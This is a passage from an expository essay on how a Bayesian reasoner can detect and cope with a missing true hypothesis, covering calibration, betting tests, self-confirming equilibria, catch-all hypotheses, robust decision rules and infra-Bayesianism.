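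Statisticians disagree about how often posterior checks miss real failures. The reasoner checks her hypotheses against the same data she fitted them to, so they will tend to match those data better than new data. Passing a check is good evidence only if a false model would probably have failed it, a requirement that the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls *severity*. The count of heads was a severe test of the pair 0.25 and 0.75, but it could not test a set containing every bias, because some bias in that set would fit any count.

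### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she uses. To check this, she writes down each forecast before the event, groups forecasts with similar probabilities, and compares each group's average forecast with how often the events in that group happened.

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian must be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. She must be equally certain of this for any subset of them, provided that she selects each forecast by a rule that doesn't depend on how the event turns out. Like Doob's theorem, this doesn't guarantee success, but it gives her a test, because she was sure that she wouldn't stay badly calibrated.

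Suppose that in the run with 55 heads, she put the chance of heads at about 0.75 on 70 of the tosses, and 38 of these landed heads. She should have expected 52 or 53, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the count is about four standard deviations too low. She can do this check without simulating anything or remembering which hypotheses she used. It also works for a doctor or an intelligence analyst whose probabilities come from judgment rather than an explicit model.

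A forecaster can be calibrated and still be missing a hypothesis. If a coin always alternates between heads and tails, someone who puts the chance of heads at 0.5 on every toss is perfectly calibrated, although every toss is predictable. She would discover the pattern if she looked separately at the tosses that follow a head, but she would have to think of doing so. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who may choose her forecasts partly at random can pass the basic calibration test in the long run, whatever happens, without knowing anything about the subject. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that she has the right hypothesis, especially if she was trying to be calibrated, and is much less informative than bad calibration.

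### Betting against one's own forecasts

Suppose the reasoner accepts bets at the odds she considers fair. When she puts the chance of heads at 0.625, for example, a £1 bet on heads pays back £1.60 if it wins. She thinks nobody can expect to profit from these bets, so if somebody makes a fortune from them, she should suspect her forecasts. She can run this test alone, with imaginary money.

The bettor starts with £1. Suppose he initially treats every bias of the coin as equally likely, so that after h heads in n tosses, he puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Before each toss, he divides all his money between heads and tails in proportion to his forecast. The reasoner pays the winning bet at her odds, and he bets the proceeds on the next toss.

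If the first toss lands heads, her forecast for the next head is 0.625 and his is 2/3. Another head would multiply his money by (2/3)/0.625 = 1.07, and a tail would multiply it by (1/3)/0.375 = 0.89. According to her forecast, he will break even on average, because 0.625 × 1.07 + 0.375 × 0.89 = 1. Each toss multiplies his money by the ratio of his probability for the outcome to hers. At the end, his money therefore equals the probability he gave to the whole sequence divided by the probability she gave it:

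(1.61 × 10^−31) / (5.43 × 10^−35) ≈ 2,970

The bettor who knew nothing about the bias has turned £1 into almost £3,000. One who had thought of the fair coin would have won about £14,500 on the first 100 tosses, only about five times as much. If the coin went on to land heads 110 times in 200 tosses, the first bettor would have about £25 million.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the reasoner's forecasts are right, the chance that the bettor's money *ever* reaches K times its starting value is at most 1/K. If the chance were higher, a bettor who started with £1 and stopped as soon as he had £K would have more than £1 on average, which is impossible when every bet is fair. So by her own forecasts, the reasoner should have given less than one chance in 2,900 to ever losing this badly, however long the betting went on.

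This bound applies to her overall forecasts, which average over her hypotheses. If one hypothesis in her set is true and has a prior of π, the chance of such a loss is at most 1/(πK). For the coin, each prior is one half, so the bound is about 1 in 1,500. But if the true hypothesis had a prior of only one in a thousand, the bound would be too weak to be useful here. The bettor might have won because she was slow to believe a hypothesis already in her set. A loss therefore suggests that a hypothesis is missing only if it is too large for a low prior to explain.

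The direct check gave a smaller probability, 1 in 92,000, but that figure is correct only if she planned to look once, after 100 tosses. If she tests a true hypothesis ten times as the data come in, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%. If she continues forever, a false alarm is certain. Ville's bound holds no matter how often she looks or when she stops.

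Interest in such tests has grown quickly in recent years. In 2021 the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed that scientists report how much money a bet against a hypothesis would have made, instead of the usual measures of significance. Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen have shown how to combine studies by multiplying the winnings, even if researchers ran the second study only because the first looked promising. Vladimir Vovk has developed bets against the assumption that the order of the observations doesn't matter. For a coin, winning such a bet is evidence against every possible bias at once, because all orders with the same number of heads are equally likely if the tosses are independent and the bias is fixed.

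### Does she need a better model first?

Many Bayesians object to testing a model without an alternative. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, so an improbable result can't by itself be a reason to reject a hypothesis. Mark Schervish concludes in his 1995 textbook, which Gelman and Shalizi quote, that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, a reasoner who is willing to consider hypotheses outside her set should add them and apply Bayes' rule. If she isn't willing to consider any others, she can't reject the whole set without giving up on probability models.

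Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can add all the hypotheses that might be right. However many models they think of in their own work, there are always others that hadn't occurred to them and that they can't dismiss. They also argue that scientists recognise that a theory has serious problems before they have a replacement. By about 1900, physicists had Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other problems to explain, and it was clear that something in Newtonian physics would have to change. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be completely right, because they are incompatible, but there is no accepted successor.

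They compare this to what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which someone relies on an agent whose aims differ from her own. The scientist delegates her reasoning to a calculation that assumes that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly true. She doesn't believe this herself, so she has to supervise the calculation from outside.

Schervish's side is right that an improbable result counts against a hypothesis only if it would be more probable under another one. But the reasoner doesn't need to know that other hypothesis in detail. She can see that a coin with a bias somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75 would often give 55 heads, which is reason enough to check the number of heads. She has no similar reason to suspect one exact sequence of heads and tails.

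The betting test avoids the dispute only partly, because the bettor's forecasts are a kind of alternative. But the reasoner doesn't have to believe them, and they need not come from a hypothesis. Suppose the bettor stakes a tenth of his money against her whenever she is 75% sure of an outcome. Her odds pay him £4 for each £1 staked, including the stake, so his money grows by 30% when she is wrong and shrinks by 10% when she is right. If she is 75% sure on 80 tosses and right on only 40, his £1 becomes 1.3^40 × 0.9^40, or about £530, and he has shown that she is overconfident without using any theory of the coin.

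### False alarms and missed ones

Every long sequence has something odd about it. If the reasoner checks 20 unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has a 64% chance of at least one. The problem is worse if she chooses the strangest-looking feature after seeing the data, because she can't say how many others she would have found equally strange.

If she chose the features in advance, she would miss surprises like the two slopes in the study of electoral districts, which the researchers found by looking. It is better to treat an unplanned discovery as a lead and test it on new data. When Gelman and Shalizi saw that one group of fairly low-income voters in New York seemed to support John McCain in 2008 much more than the groups on either side, they suggested looking at other surveys. With the betting test, she can also divide the initial £1 among 20 bettors, each of whom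 looks for a different pattern. Ville's bound applies to their combined money. If one of them multiplies his share by 2,970, together they have at least £148, which is still hard to explain as luck.

An alarm may also make the evidence against a hypothesis look stronger than it is. Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses. That is two standard deviations above the average for a fair coin, which many researchers would call significant. Yet the result is about 11 times as probable if the coin is fair as it is if all biases are equally likely, so a bettor who used that even spread to bet against the fair coin would have lost most of his money.

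The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often her hypothesis sets contain the true hypothesis. Suppose nine in ten do, and her test raises an alarm for half of the sets that lack it and 5% of the sets that contain it. In 1,000 problems she would get 50 correct alarms and 45 false ones. She therefore has reason to investigate an alarm before changing anything. The same applies to any rule with a fixed threshold, including Ortoleva's rule for reconsidering a prior.

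With enough data, a test of a model will almost certainly detect even trivial errors. If a coin's real chance of heads is 0.501 and a reasoner assumes 0.5, the number of heads after ten million tosses will typically be about six standard deviations from what the reasoner expects, though hardly any decision would depend on the difference. Gelman and Shalizi therefore look for the particular errors that would undermine the conclusions they want to draw.

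The tests differ a lot in how much computation they need. Estimating a probability of 1 in 92,000 by simulation takes millions of runs, although a few hundred are enough to see that none of them looks like the real one. Repeated simulation is practical for coins, but not for a model that takes a week to run once. Calibration and betting tests need only forecasts already made, so they suit a bounded reasoner better.

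No test that a computer can run will catch every failure. Suppose a reasoner always puts the chance of heads at 0.5 and checks for a missing hypothesis by seeing whether a bettor can profit at her odds. A program that works out each of his bets in advance can produce an outcome that leaves him no richer, much as a program can defeat any computable predictor. The bettor never profits, so the reasoner sees no reason to worry.

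### A wrong model that survives every rival

A more common problem is that someone whose actions affect what she observes may never do anything that would make her forecasts fail. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent who repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. She uses one model at a time, estimates any unknown quantities in it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions that look best under it. She also keeps track of one rival model.

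After each result she calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the results so far under the rival model divided by their probability under her current model. If the factor is above a *switching threshold* α greater than one, she adopts the rival, and she may later switch back by the same rule. A high threshold can represent stubbornness or the effort of learning a new way of thinking.

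One of Ba's examples is an overconfident worker whose average output is (effort + ability) × return to effort. His ability is 1, but he is sure that it is 3. The return to effort is 2, but he has to estimate it. He eventually concludes that it is 1, and so makes an effort of 1. His model then predicts an average output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4, which matches the real average of (1 + 1) × 2 = 4 because his two errors cancel. He would be better off with an effort of 2, where his model predicts an output of 5 and he would get 6. But he has no reason to try this, so he never sees his model's prediction fail.

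Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The agent takes the actions that are best according to her beliefs, and her beliefs are exactly right about the results of those actions, though they may be wrong about the results of actions she doesn't take. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive any rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which someone who never doubted the model could settle permanently.

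Ville's inequality explains why. As long as the agent stays in the equilibrium, her model forecasts what she sees as well as the truth does, so a rival can get ahead only by luck. The chance that a rival ever gets ahead of the truth by a factor of α is at most 1/α. This bound limits false alarms against a true model, but it also limits the chance of detecting a false model whose errors no longer affect its forecasts.

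The agent also has to start fairly close to the equilibrium. With a threshold of 10, she needs a prior of at least 10% on the values that support the equilibrium, or some rival will keep displacing her model. Ba concludes that anyone who wants to change another person's mind with a new model should propose it before that person's beliefs become entrenched. In a later version of the work, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba argues that a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can outlast a complex correct one. This makes sense because a complex model has to spread its prior more thinly.

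Pessimism can persist in the same way. Ba describes an investor who chooses each period between a safe asset and several risky ones. Suppose the safe asset returns 3% and the best risky one returns 5% on average. An investor who believes that no risky asset can return more than 2% will always choose the safe one, so he never sees a risky return that could prove him wrong. An investor who is sure that every risky asset returns at least 8% will buy one and be disappointed, and a slightly less optimistic model will predict the returns better than his. Investors who are only mildly too pessimistic or too optimistic can keep their errors, because they can attribute unexpected returns to the particular assets they bought.

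Ba shows that if some rival can displace a model, then so can a rival that is almost identical to the model. Considering small changes is therefore enough to replace such a model, as long as the changes can go in any direction. But an agent who refuses to consider some directions can keep a wrong model even when its errors are visible.

In another version of the example, the worker's ability is 1 and his teammate's is 3, but he believes that both are 2. He therefore expects an average output of 8, but the real average is 9. He also expects his performance reviews to average 4, but they average 1. A lower estimate of his own ability would fit the reviews better, but he takes for granted that he is at least as good as his teammate. He would have to lower his estimate of her as well, which would make the output even harder to explain. No nearby model that he is willing to consider does better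 overall, so he can go on believing his own.

A predictive check would expose him almost immediately. The standard deviation of a single review is about 1.4, so after four reviews the average would typically be four standard deviations too low. Ba's agent doesn't notice because she only compares models with each other, which was also the trouble with posterior odds. (The economists In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa have studied agents who test their model directly against the results.)

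### Too many rivals

Considering more rival models doesn't always help. Suppose one of a factory's twelve machines breaks down each month, each equally likely, and only a breakdown of machine 1 costs anything. The manager starts with the correct model and a switching threshold of 10. She then considers twelve rivals. Each predicts that a particular machine is almost certain to break down next unless she pays for a maintenance contract. If she pays, all the rivals make the same predictions as the correct model.

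She has no reason to pay yet. In the first month machine 7 breaks down. The rival model that predicted this gave it a probability of about 0.92, while the correct model gave it 0.083. The Bayes factor is 11, so she switches to the rival. According to her new model, machine 1 is slightly more likely to break down without the contract, so she buys the contract if it is cheap enough. From then on every model makes the same forecasts, so she will pay for a useless contract forever.

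This is the same problem as checking 20 features, because one of the twelve rivals was bound to be right about the first breakdown. Ba proves that the original results still hold if the threshold is greater than the number of rivals. A manager with a threshold of 13 would have kept the correct model that month, but she would also be slower to replace a wrong model with a better one.

### Snakes and sunrises

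In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) contrast two stories about people who are wrong about what causes what. In the first, which may be a legend, a governor in British-ruled India offers a bounty for dead cobras to reduce their number. People breed cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. In the second, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun has risen after every ritual, as they expected.

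The governor and the tribe were both certain of a false model, but only the governor learns that he was wrong. Under his model, the best action was the one that would refute it. He expected the snakes to disappear, and when their number grew instead, which his model had ruled out, he had to abandon the model. The tribe could refute their belief by sleeping late once, but the belief itself gives them a strong reason not to.

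Halpern and colleagues also consider someone who suspects that her model is incomplete. She gives each action some probability of producing a surprise, and puts a value on the discovery without knowing what it would be. She may still choose not to experiment. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 to the tribe, the effort of the ritual subtracts 1, and each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If they are right that the sun needs the ritual, skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If they are wrong, they would discover that the sun rises without it, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Even if they valued this discovery correctly, they should skip the ritual only if they thought there was at least a 47% chance of being wrong.

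A person may keep changing her mind without suspecting that both of her models are false if the world is more random than either predicts. In another of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right. In one of her two models, right wins 75% of the time and left wins 50%, and in the other the rates are reversed. In fact, both win 50% of the time. When she chooses right, she wins only half the time, which gradually convinces her that left is better. She then switches to left, wins only half the time again, and gradually becomes convinced that right is better.

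Both models allow every result, so she never rules either out. But a calibration check would reveal the problem. She always picks the side she thinks is better, and whatever her credences, she puts her chance of winning at 62.5% or more. She should therefore expect at least 250 wins in 400 rounds, but she will have about 200, which is more than five standard deviations too few.

Some self-confirming beliefs don't last. Jin describes a bank that pays to lend only to two kinds of applicant because it expects to lose money on everyone else. Its results never contradict this belief. But the bank predicts its profits using a neural network with adjustable weights, and the weights that justify the policy have to cancel exactly for both kinds of applicant. As with the worker's stalled career, the bank comes to favor the explanation that needs fewer coincidences, in this case that applicants' characteristics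 make no difference to profit. The policy is then a waste of money, so the bank can't stick to it forever, whereas the tribe's belief can last because its prior rules out the truth.

A reasoner may also fail to notice that a model is wrong because it brings good results. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) compares models by how well the people who hold them do in games against others. People with a wrong model sometimes do better than people with the correct one. Suppose two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and one believes that driving straight on is safe whatever the other does. The other driver knows he believes this, and swerves. The first driver gets the best possible result, and his experience agrees with his model each time. If he judged the model by his results, he would have no reason to correct it.

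### Evidence that nobody keeps

A reasoner may also see evidence against her model and ignore it. Ba cites work by Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein on people who would realise their model was wrong if they noticed something implausible, but who pay attention only to what the model makes relevant.

A reasoner who uses her memory efficiently can fail to notice that the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose she is sure that the tosses of a coin are independent and that its bias is fixed. The numbers of heads and tails then contain everything she needs for Bayes' rule, so she has no reason to record the order of the tosses. If the coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 100 tosses, her record shows only 50 heads and 50 tails, which is what she would expect from a fair coin. To find the pattern, she would have had to record the order, even though it was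 irrelevant under every hypothesis she held.

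## What should one believe and do while the true hypothesis may be missing?

A failed check is a reason to look for a new hypothesis, but finding one can take decades, as it did with Mercury's orbit. In the meantime, a reasoner still has to make forecasts and decisions. Even if her hypotheses have passed every check, she may reasonably suspect that the true one is not among them.

### The catch-all

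In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested that scientists keep an open mind by adding a *catch-all* hypothesis to their list, namely that none of the others is true. A scientist who gives the catch-all some credence doesn't have to treat the best theory she knows as nearly certain just because its known rivals have failed.

Salmon saw that the catch-all has no definite likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen takes the precautions and about 1 in 3,000 if it doesn't.

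Suppose she started with a prior of 0.1 for the catch-all and 0.45 for each kind of kitchen. The posterior of the catch-all then depends on how probable five positive tests are if neither hypothesis about the kitchen is true.

| Probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0007 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.999 |

She has no good way to choose a row. The catch-all covers faulty tests, sabotage, a bad batch of eggs and explanations she hasn't imagined. Each gives five positives a different probability, and she would need a prior for every one to average them.

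Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the figure open. They define the catch-all as the set of all probability distributions over the evidence that no current theory produces, and write τ for its prior and x for the probability that it gives to the evidence. Shimony had advised against putting a number on the prior, and they agree, because scientists usually choose priors by comparing theories and the catch-all isn't a theory. If P₀(h) is the prior that hypothesis h would have without the catch-all, then

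P(h | e) = (1 − τ) × P₀(h) × P(e | h) / [(1 − τ) × (sum over every listed h′ of P₀(h′) × P(e | h′)) + τ × x]

The inspector can't calculate this, but she can compare her two hypotheses. The unknown quantities cancel when she divides one posterior by the other, as in Salmon's comparison of two theories, so a careless kitchen is still over three million times as probable as a careful one. Both hypotheses also gave the results a very low probability, which is a reason to look for a third.

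She can't say how probable it is that the kitchen is careless, and Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this consequence. On their account, all her credences are conditional on the true hypothesis being on her list, which she can suppose without believing. Most of the time she reasons like an ordinary Bayesian and doesn't mention the catch-all. She brings it back only when she has a new hypothesis to add.

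Conditional credences can still be accurate. Fuchs and Hartmann find that a reasoner who lacks the true theory ranks the known theories in the same order as an ideal reasoner who knows every theory, if the first reasoner knows enough about what the known theories predict. A detective who has overlooked the murderer can therefore still be right that the evidence points to the gardener more than to the cook. But she shouldn't arrest the gardener on that basis, and the inspector shouldn't close the restaurant. Both decisions depend on how the leading hypothesis compares with all the alternatives, including those not yet considered.

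Keeping an open mind in this way has another drawback. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) shows that when hypotheses are added along the way, Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the truth. The method can fail to converge if false hypotheses keep being added, each tailored to fit the data so far. The paper proposes a modified method that restores a version of the guarantee.

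### How large should its share be?

Someone who has to act needs at least a rough value for τ, but the formula allows any value between zero and one. A thorough sceptic can set τ very close to one and still learn which of her theories is doing best. Someone who is almost certain of her theories can keep τ tiny, as a reserve for possibilities she has dismissed.

If the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly, a reasoner can use her own records to estimate the chance that the true hypothesis is missing. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a doctor has identified the causes of 100 fevers, and 12 of these causes have appeared only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next patient's fever has a cause new to her is 12/100, or 12%.

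This is because, if she shuffled her 100 records and read them in order, the last would show a new cause only if no other record had the same one, which is true of 12 of the records. If the next patient is like the last record in a shuffled pile, the chance of a new cause is also about 12%. With so few records, the estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

The doctor can also use this method to estimate what the catch-all predicts. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients had a rash, including 6 of the 12 whose causes appeared once. By the same argument, the next patient has a 6% chance of having both a rash and a new cause. If the patient has a rash, the doctor should raise the probability of the catch-all from 12% to 6/20, or 30%. She has a likelihood for the catch-all here because causes that used to be new to her are a fair sample of those that still are.

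This works only if her patients keep coming from the same population, in effectively random order. A new epidemic would break that assumption. She also has to recognise a new cause when she meets one, because she won't count a new disease that she records as influenza.

Scientific theories violate the assumptions much more badly. A historian listing the major theories of gravity will count each one once, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the next will be new. This is true but useless. Theories also aren't random draws from a fixed population, since people tend to find the easy ones first and build later ones from them.

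Independent suggestions look more promising. If 20 engineers each name five ways that a bridge could fail, and 12 of the 100 suggestions are ones that no other engineer made, the next suggestion has about a 12% chance of being new. But this estimates what engineers will say, whereas the catch-all concerns what will happen to the bridge. If their training leads them all to overlook the same fault, the estimate could be close to zero even though that fault is the most likely one.

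### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford instead used history to estimate the size of the catch-all in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory by elimination, keeping the best explanation they can think of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that later scientists accepted. He argues that the evidence at the time supported these *unconceived alternatives* about as well as it supported the chosen theory.

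Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's traits to its offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. Francis Galton and August Weismann did consider this, but they overlooked other possibilities that their successors took up. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious rivals to their own fundamental theories.

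Ludwig Fahrbach replies that the past is a poor guide because science has grown so much. He points out that scientists have done most of their work since about 1950, and that the most successful theories have been stable over that period. The record looks much better if we measure history by the amount of research instead of by years. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. If so, the extra scientists are mostly exploring the kinds of ideas that others have already considered.

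Anjan Chakravartty replies that an unconceived alternative need not contradict the parts of a theory that made it successful. For example, Einstein's theory kept most of Newton's predictions about the planets. Chakravartty seems right about many cases, but Stanford objects that scientists usually find out which parts to keep only after they have the new theory.

Giving the catch-all a large share of the probability may also do little harm. A physicist could think that general relativity is probably not exactly true and still be almost certain when the next eclipse will happen. Any serious successor would have to match the predictions that general relativity has got right, so the theories in the catch-all that she should take seriously agree with it about eclipses. They may disagree completely about the inside of a black hole. She therefore needs different levels of doubt for different forecasts,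 which a single value of τ doesn't provide.

### Evidence that there are no alternatives

If scientists have searched hard for a rival theory and found none, that may be a reason to lower the probability of the catch-all. Supporters of string theory argue this way. They can't yet test it directly, but they say decades of work have produced no equally promising way to unify gravity with the other forces.

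In 2015 the philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved that this *no-alternatives argument* can be sound Bayesian reasoning. A failed search makes it more probable that few rivals exist, and the fewer rivals exist, the more probable it is that the known theory is right. (By "right" they mean that it agrees with all the data in its field, including future data, which is less than being true.)

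Suppose a physicist thinks a problem has either one possible solution or ten, and gives each case a credence of 0.5. She knows of one theory and has no reason to favor it over the nine possible rivals. Her credence in it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Then a long search turns up no rival.

| Difficulty of finding rivals | Chance of finding none if nine exist | Credence in the theory after the search |
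|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Easy or hard, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.57 |

The argument always raises her credence here, but only very slightly if rivals are hard to find, as Stanford's examples suggest they usually are in fundamental science. In the middle row, the failed search also raises her credence that the problem is hard from 0.5 to 0.63. The argument also requires her to think that there might be only a few possible solutions. If she is sure that there are infinitely many, it does not raise her credence.

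In 1910 a physicist could have pointed out that fifty years of work on Mercury's orbit had produced no good rival to Newton's theory. According to the no-alternatives argument, this was evidence for Newton's theory. It would have been reasonable to give that evidence some weight, but a physicist with a better estimate of how hard it is to invent a theory of gravity would have given it little.

### Acting on a model one doesn't trust

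So the catch-all's share is usually uncertain, and what it predicts is more uncertain still. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule that requires neither. A central bank, for example, has to set interest rates using a model that its own economists know to be simplified. Their *multiplier rule* is the one-model case of the rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use for misspecification. With a single model q, the value of an act f is

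V(f) = [minimum over every p of (expected utility of f under p + λ × D(p‖q))]

One can think of this as a game against an opponent who chooses the real probabilities p. He wants her to do badly, but he has to pay her λ units of utility for every nat of KL divergence between p and her model. A larger λ again means more trust in the model. The minimum works out as

V(f) = −λ × log[sum over every state s of q(s) × exp(−u(f(s)) / λ)]

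Suppose her model gives a bet an even chance of paying 100 or nothing, in units of utility.

| λ | Value of the bet | Chance of winning that the opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 48.8 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 38.0 | 0.27 |

Formenti describes a wider family of rules in which the opponent's penalty for choosing p can depend on p in other ways. The maxmin rule belongs to this family because under it the opponent can choose any probability in a given set without penalty, but no probability outside it.

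Because V(f) is a minimum, the multiplier rule guarantees that the real expected utility of an act is at least V(f) − λ × D(p‖q), whatever the real probabilities p are. If the real chance of winning is 0.4, the divergence is 0.020 nats. With λ = 100, the guaranteed minimum for a model this far off is 38 − 2 = 36, and the bet is in fact worth 40. With λ = 1,000, the guaranteed minimum is only about 29. The more cautious rule, with the smaller λ, gives the bet a lower value, but its guaranteed minimum falls more slowly as the model's error grows.

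To choose λ, Hansen and Sargent recommend asking whether the data could already have ruled out the opponent's choice. Suppose she has seen 100 similar bets. A statistical test between a chance of 0.5 and one of 0.475 would be wrong about 40% of the time, so she can reasonably worry about 0.475. If λ = 100, the opponent chooses 0.27. A test between 0.5 and 0.27 would be wrong only about 1% of the time, so she would be guarding against an error that she would almost certainly have noticed.

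The formula also shows that ranking acts by V(f) gives the same order as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−u/λ). Someone who distrusts her only model therefore chooses exactly like someone who trusts it completely but dislikes risk more. She avoids Sir Percy's problems, since she behaves like an ordinary Bayesian and never pays to avoid free information. But nobody could tell from these choices whether she fears a missing hypothesis or just dislikes risk.

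For a set Q of models, the rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues amounts to working out the multiplier value separately for each model and taking the lowest:

V(f) = [minimum over every q in Q of (−λ × log[sum over every s of q(s) × exp(−u(f(s)) / λ)])]

If the models give chances of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, and λ = 100, the bet is worth 29 instead of 38. Formenti uses a newer version of the theory that can also average over the models, with extra weight on those under which the act does badly.

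Someone with λ = 100 will pay at most 38 for a bet that is worth 50 if her original model is right. If it is, then she gives up as much as 12 units each time she turns the bet down. With λ = 1,000 she gives up at most 1.2.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The multiplier rule suits a model that is slightly wrong everywhere, but a bounded reasoner may understand one part of her world perfectly and the rest not at all. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who study the theory of artificial agents, began publishing a theory of learning for this situation, called *infra-Bayesianism*. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open.

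Suppose a coin lands heads on every even-numbered toss, and the odd-numbered tosses follow a rule too complicated for the reasoner to discover. Before each toss she may bet £1 on heads or tails at even odds, or sit out. Every complete description of the coin she can come up with is false, but she can state the true partial hypothesis that even tosses land heads and odd tosses may do anything. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all distributions in which even tosses land heads. If she judges each plan by the worst distribution in that set, she will bet on heads in the even tosses, sit out the odd ones, and make £50 in every 100 tosses.

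The reasoner doesn't have to know which partial hypothesis is true. She gives each a prior, works out how well each plan would do in the worst case under each hypothesis, and chooses the plan whose worst-case results have the highest average, weighted by the priors. The proof that she learns assumes that her hypotheses are *learnable*, which means that a single plan would do well in the long run whichever of them is true. Then, if the real world fits one of the hypotheses, her average result eventually becomes at least as good as the best that this hypothesis can guarantee. So she needs only a true partial hypothesis in her set, rather than realizability.

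The strength of the guarantee depends on the hypothesis. "Anything may happen" is true of every world, but it guarantees nothing. The theory also doesn't guarantee that she will do as well as someone who knows the rule for the odd tosses and makes £100. If the odd tosses land heads 90% of the time, sitting them out costs her £40 per 100 tosses on average. She could recover most of that if she thought of this more precise hypothesis and added it to her set.

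Kosoy and Appel also changed how the reasoner updates. Under their rule, she keeps track of what her plan would have earned if events had turned out differently, so a plan that was best at the start remains best later. Sir Percy, by contrast, agreed to a bet and then backed out when he saw the fair coin land. The drawback of their rule is that her choices can depend on outcomes she already knows didn't happen, the same oddity that arises for people who stick to their plans when betting on Ellsberg's urn.

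So far the theory is mostly mathematics. In 2024 Kosoy proved explicit limits on how much an agent can lose while learning in a simple case. In that case, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, and an adversary partly controls the results. Running the general method on a realistic problem would be far harder than ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

### Robustness without a model

Each of these rules starts from some description of what might go wrong. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that evolution works without such a description. Designers of artificial agents usually collect the situations they can anticipate, train one system to handle them, and release it into a changing world. Evolution instead keeps producing different organisms, and the world removes those that can't cope. The paper calls this "diversify-and-filter".

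One of its examples is the zebra mussel, which reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s in ships' ballast tanks and soon outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. The lakes were unlike anything the mussels' ancestors had faced. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to several features of evolution working together. Evolution produces a great variety of ways to live and tests them for as long as the lineage lasts. Each species that adapts creates new problems for the others. Evolution can also change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

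Some pines, for instance, keep their seeds in closed cones until a fire has cleared the ground. A plant can benefit from holding seeds back without knowing what it is preparing for. Suppose a seed that sprouts produces ten new seeds in a normal year and none in a disastrous one. One lineage sprouts all its seeds every year, while another keeps half of them dormant and so multiplies by 5.5 in a normal year. After nine normal years, the first lineage has about 217 times as many seeds as the second. A single disaster leaves the first with none and the second with half of what it had.

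If no disaster comes, caution leaves a lineage worse off by that factor of 217. Caution can still be worthwhile for the lineage as a whole, because one disaster in any year wipes out a lineage that held nothing back.

It is less clear that evolution handles the unforeseen. Pines have adapted to fire because their ancestors met many fires. People remember zebra mussels because they succeeded, but most species that arrive in a new place do not become pests. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years before they died out. Usually some lineage survives, but a huge number of organisms with unsuitable traits die. A person with one life and one career can't use the method in that form.

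A society or an industry can maintain several different models at once. Lehman and colleagues warn that many copies of one system can all fail together, as when hundreds of self-driving cars meet the same rare weather on the same day. Banks that all use the same risk model are in a similar position. The drawback of maintaining different models is that most of them will be worse than the best one in ordinary times. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) suggests combining optimisation for well-defined problems with an open-ended search for novelty to supply solutions and goals that nobody had specified.

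### The plain Bayesian advice

A Bayesian who gives the catch-all some credence can maximize expected utility as usual, without a new rule for caution. She should already look for new hypotheses, keep her options open and put off irreversible decisions whenever the benefits are large enough.

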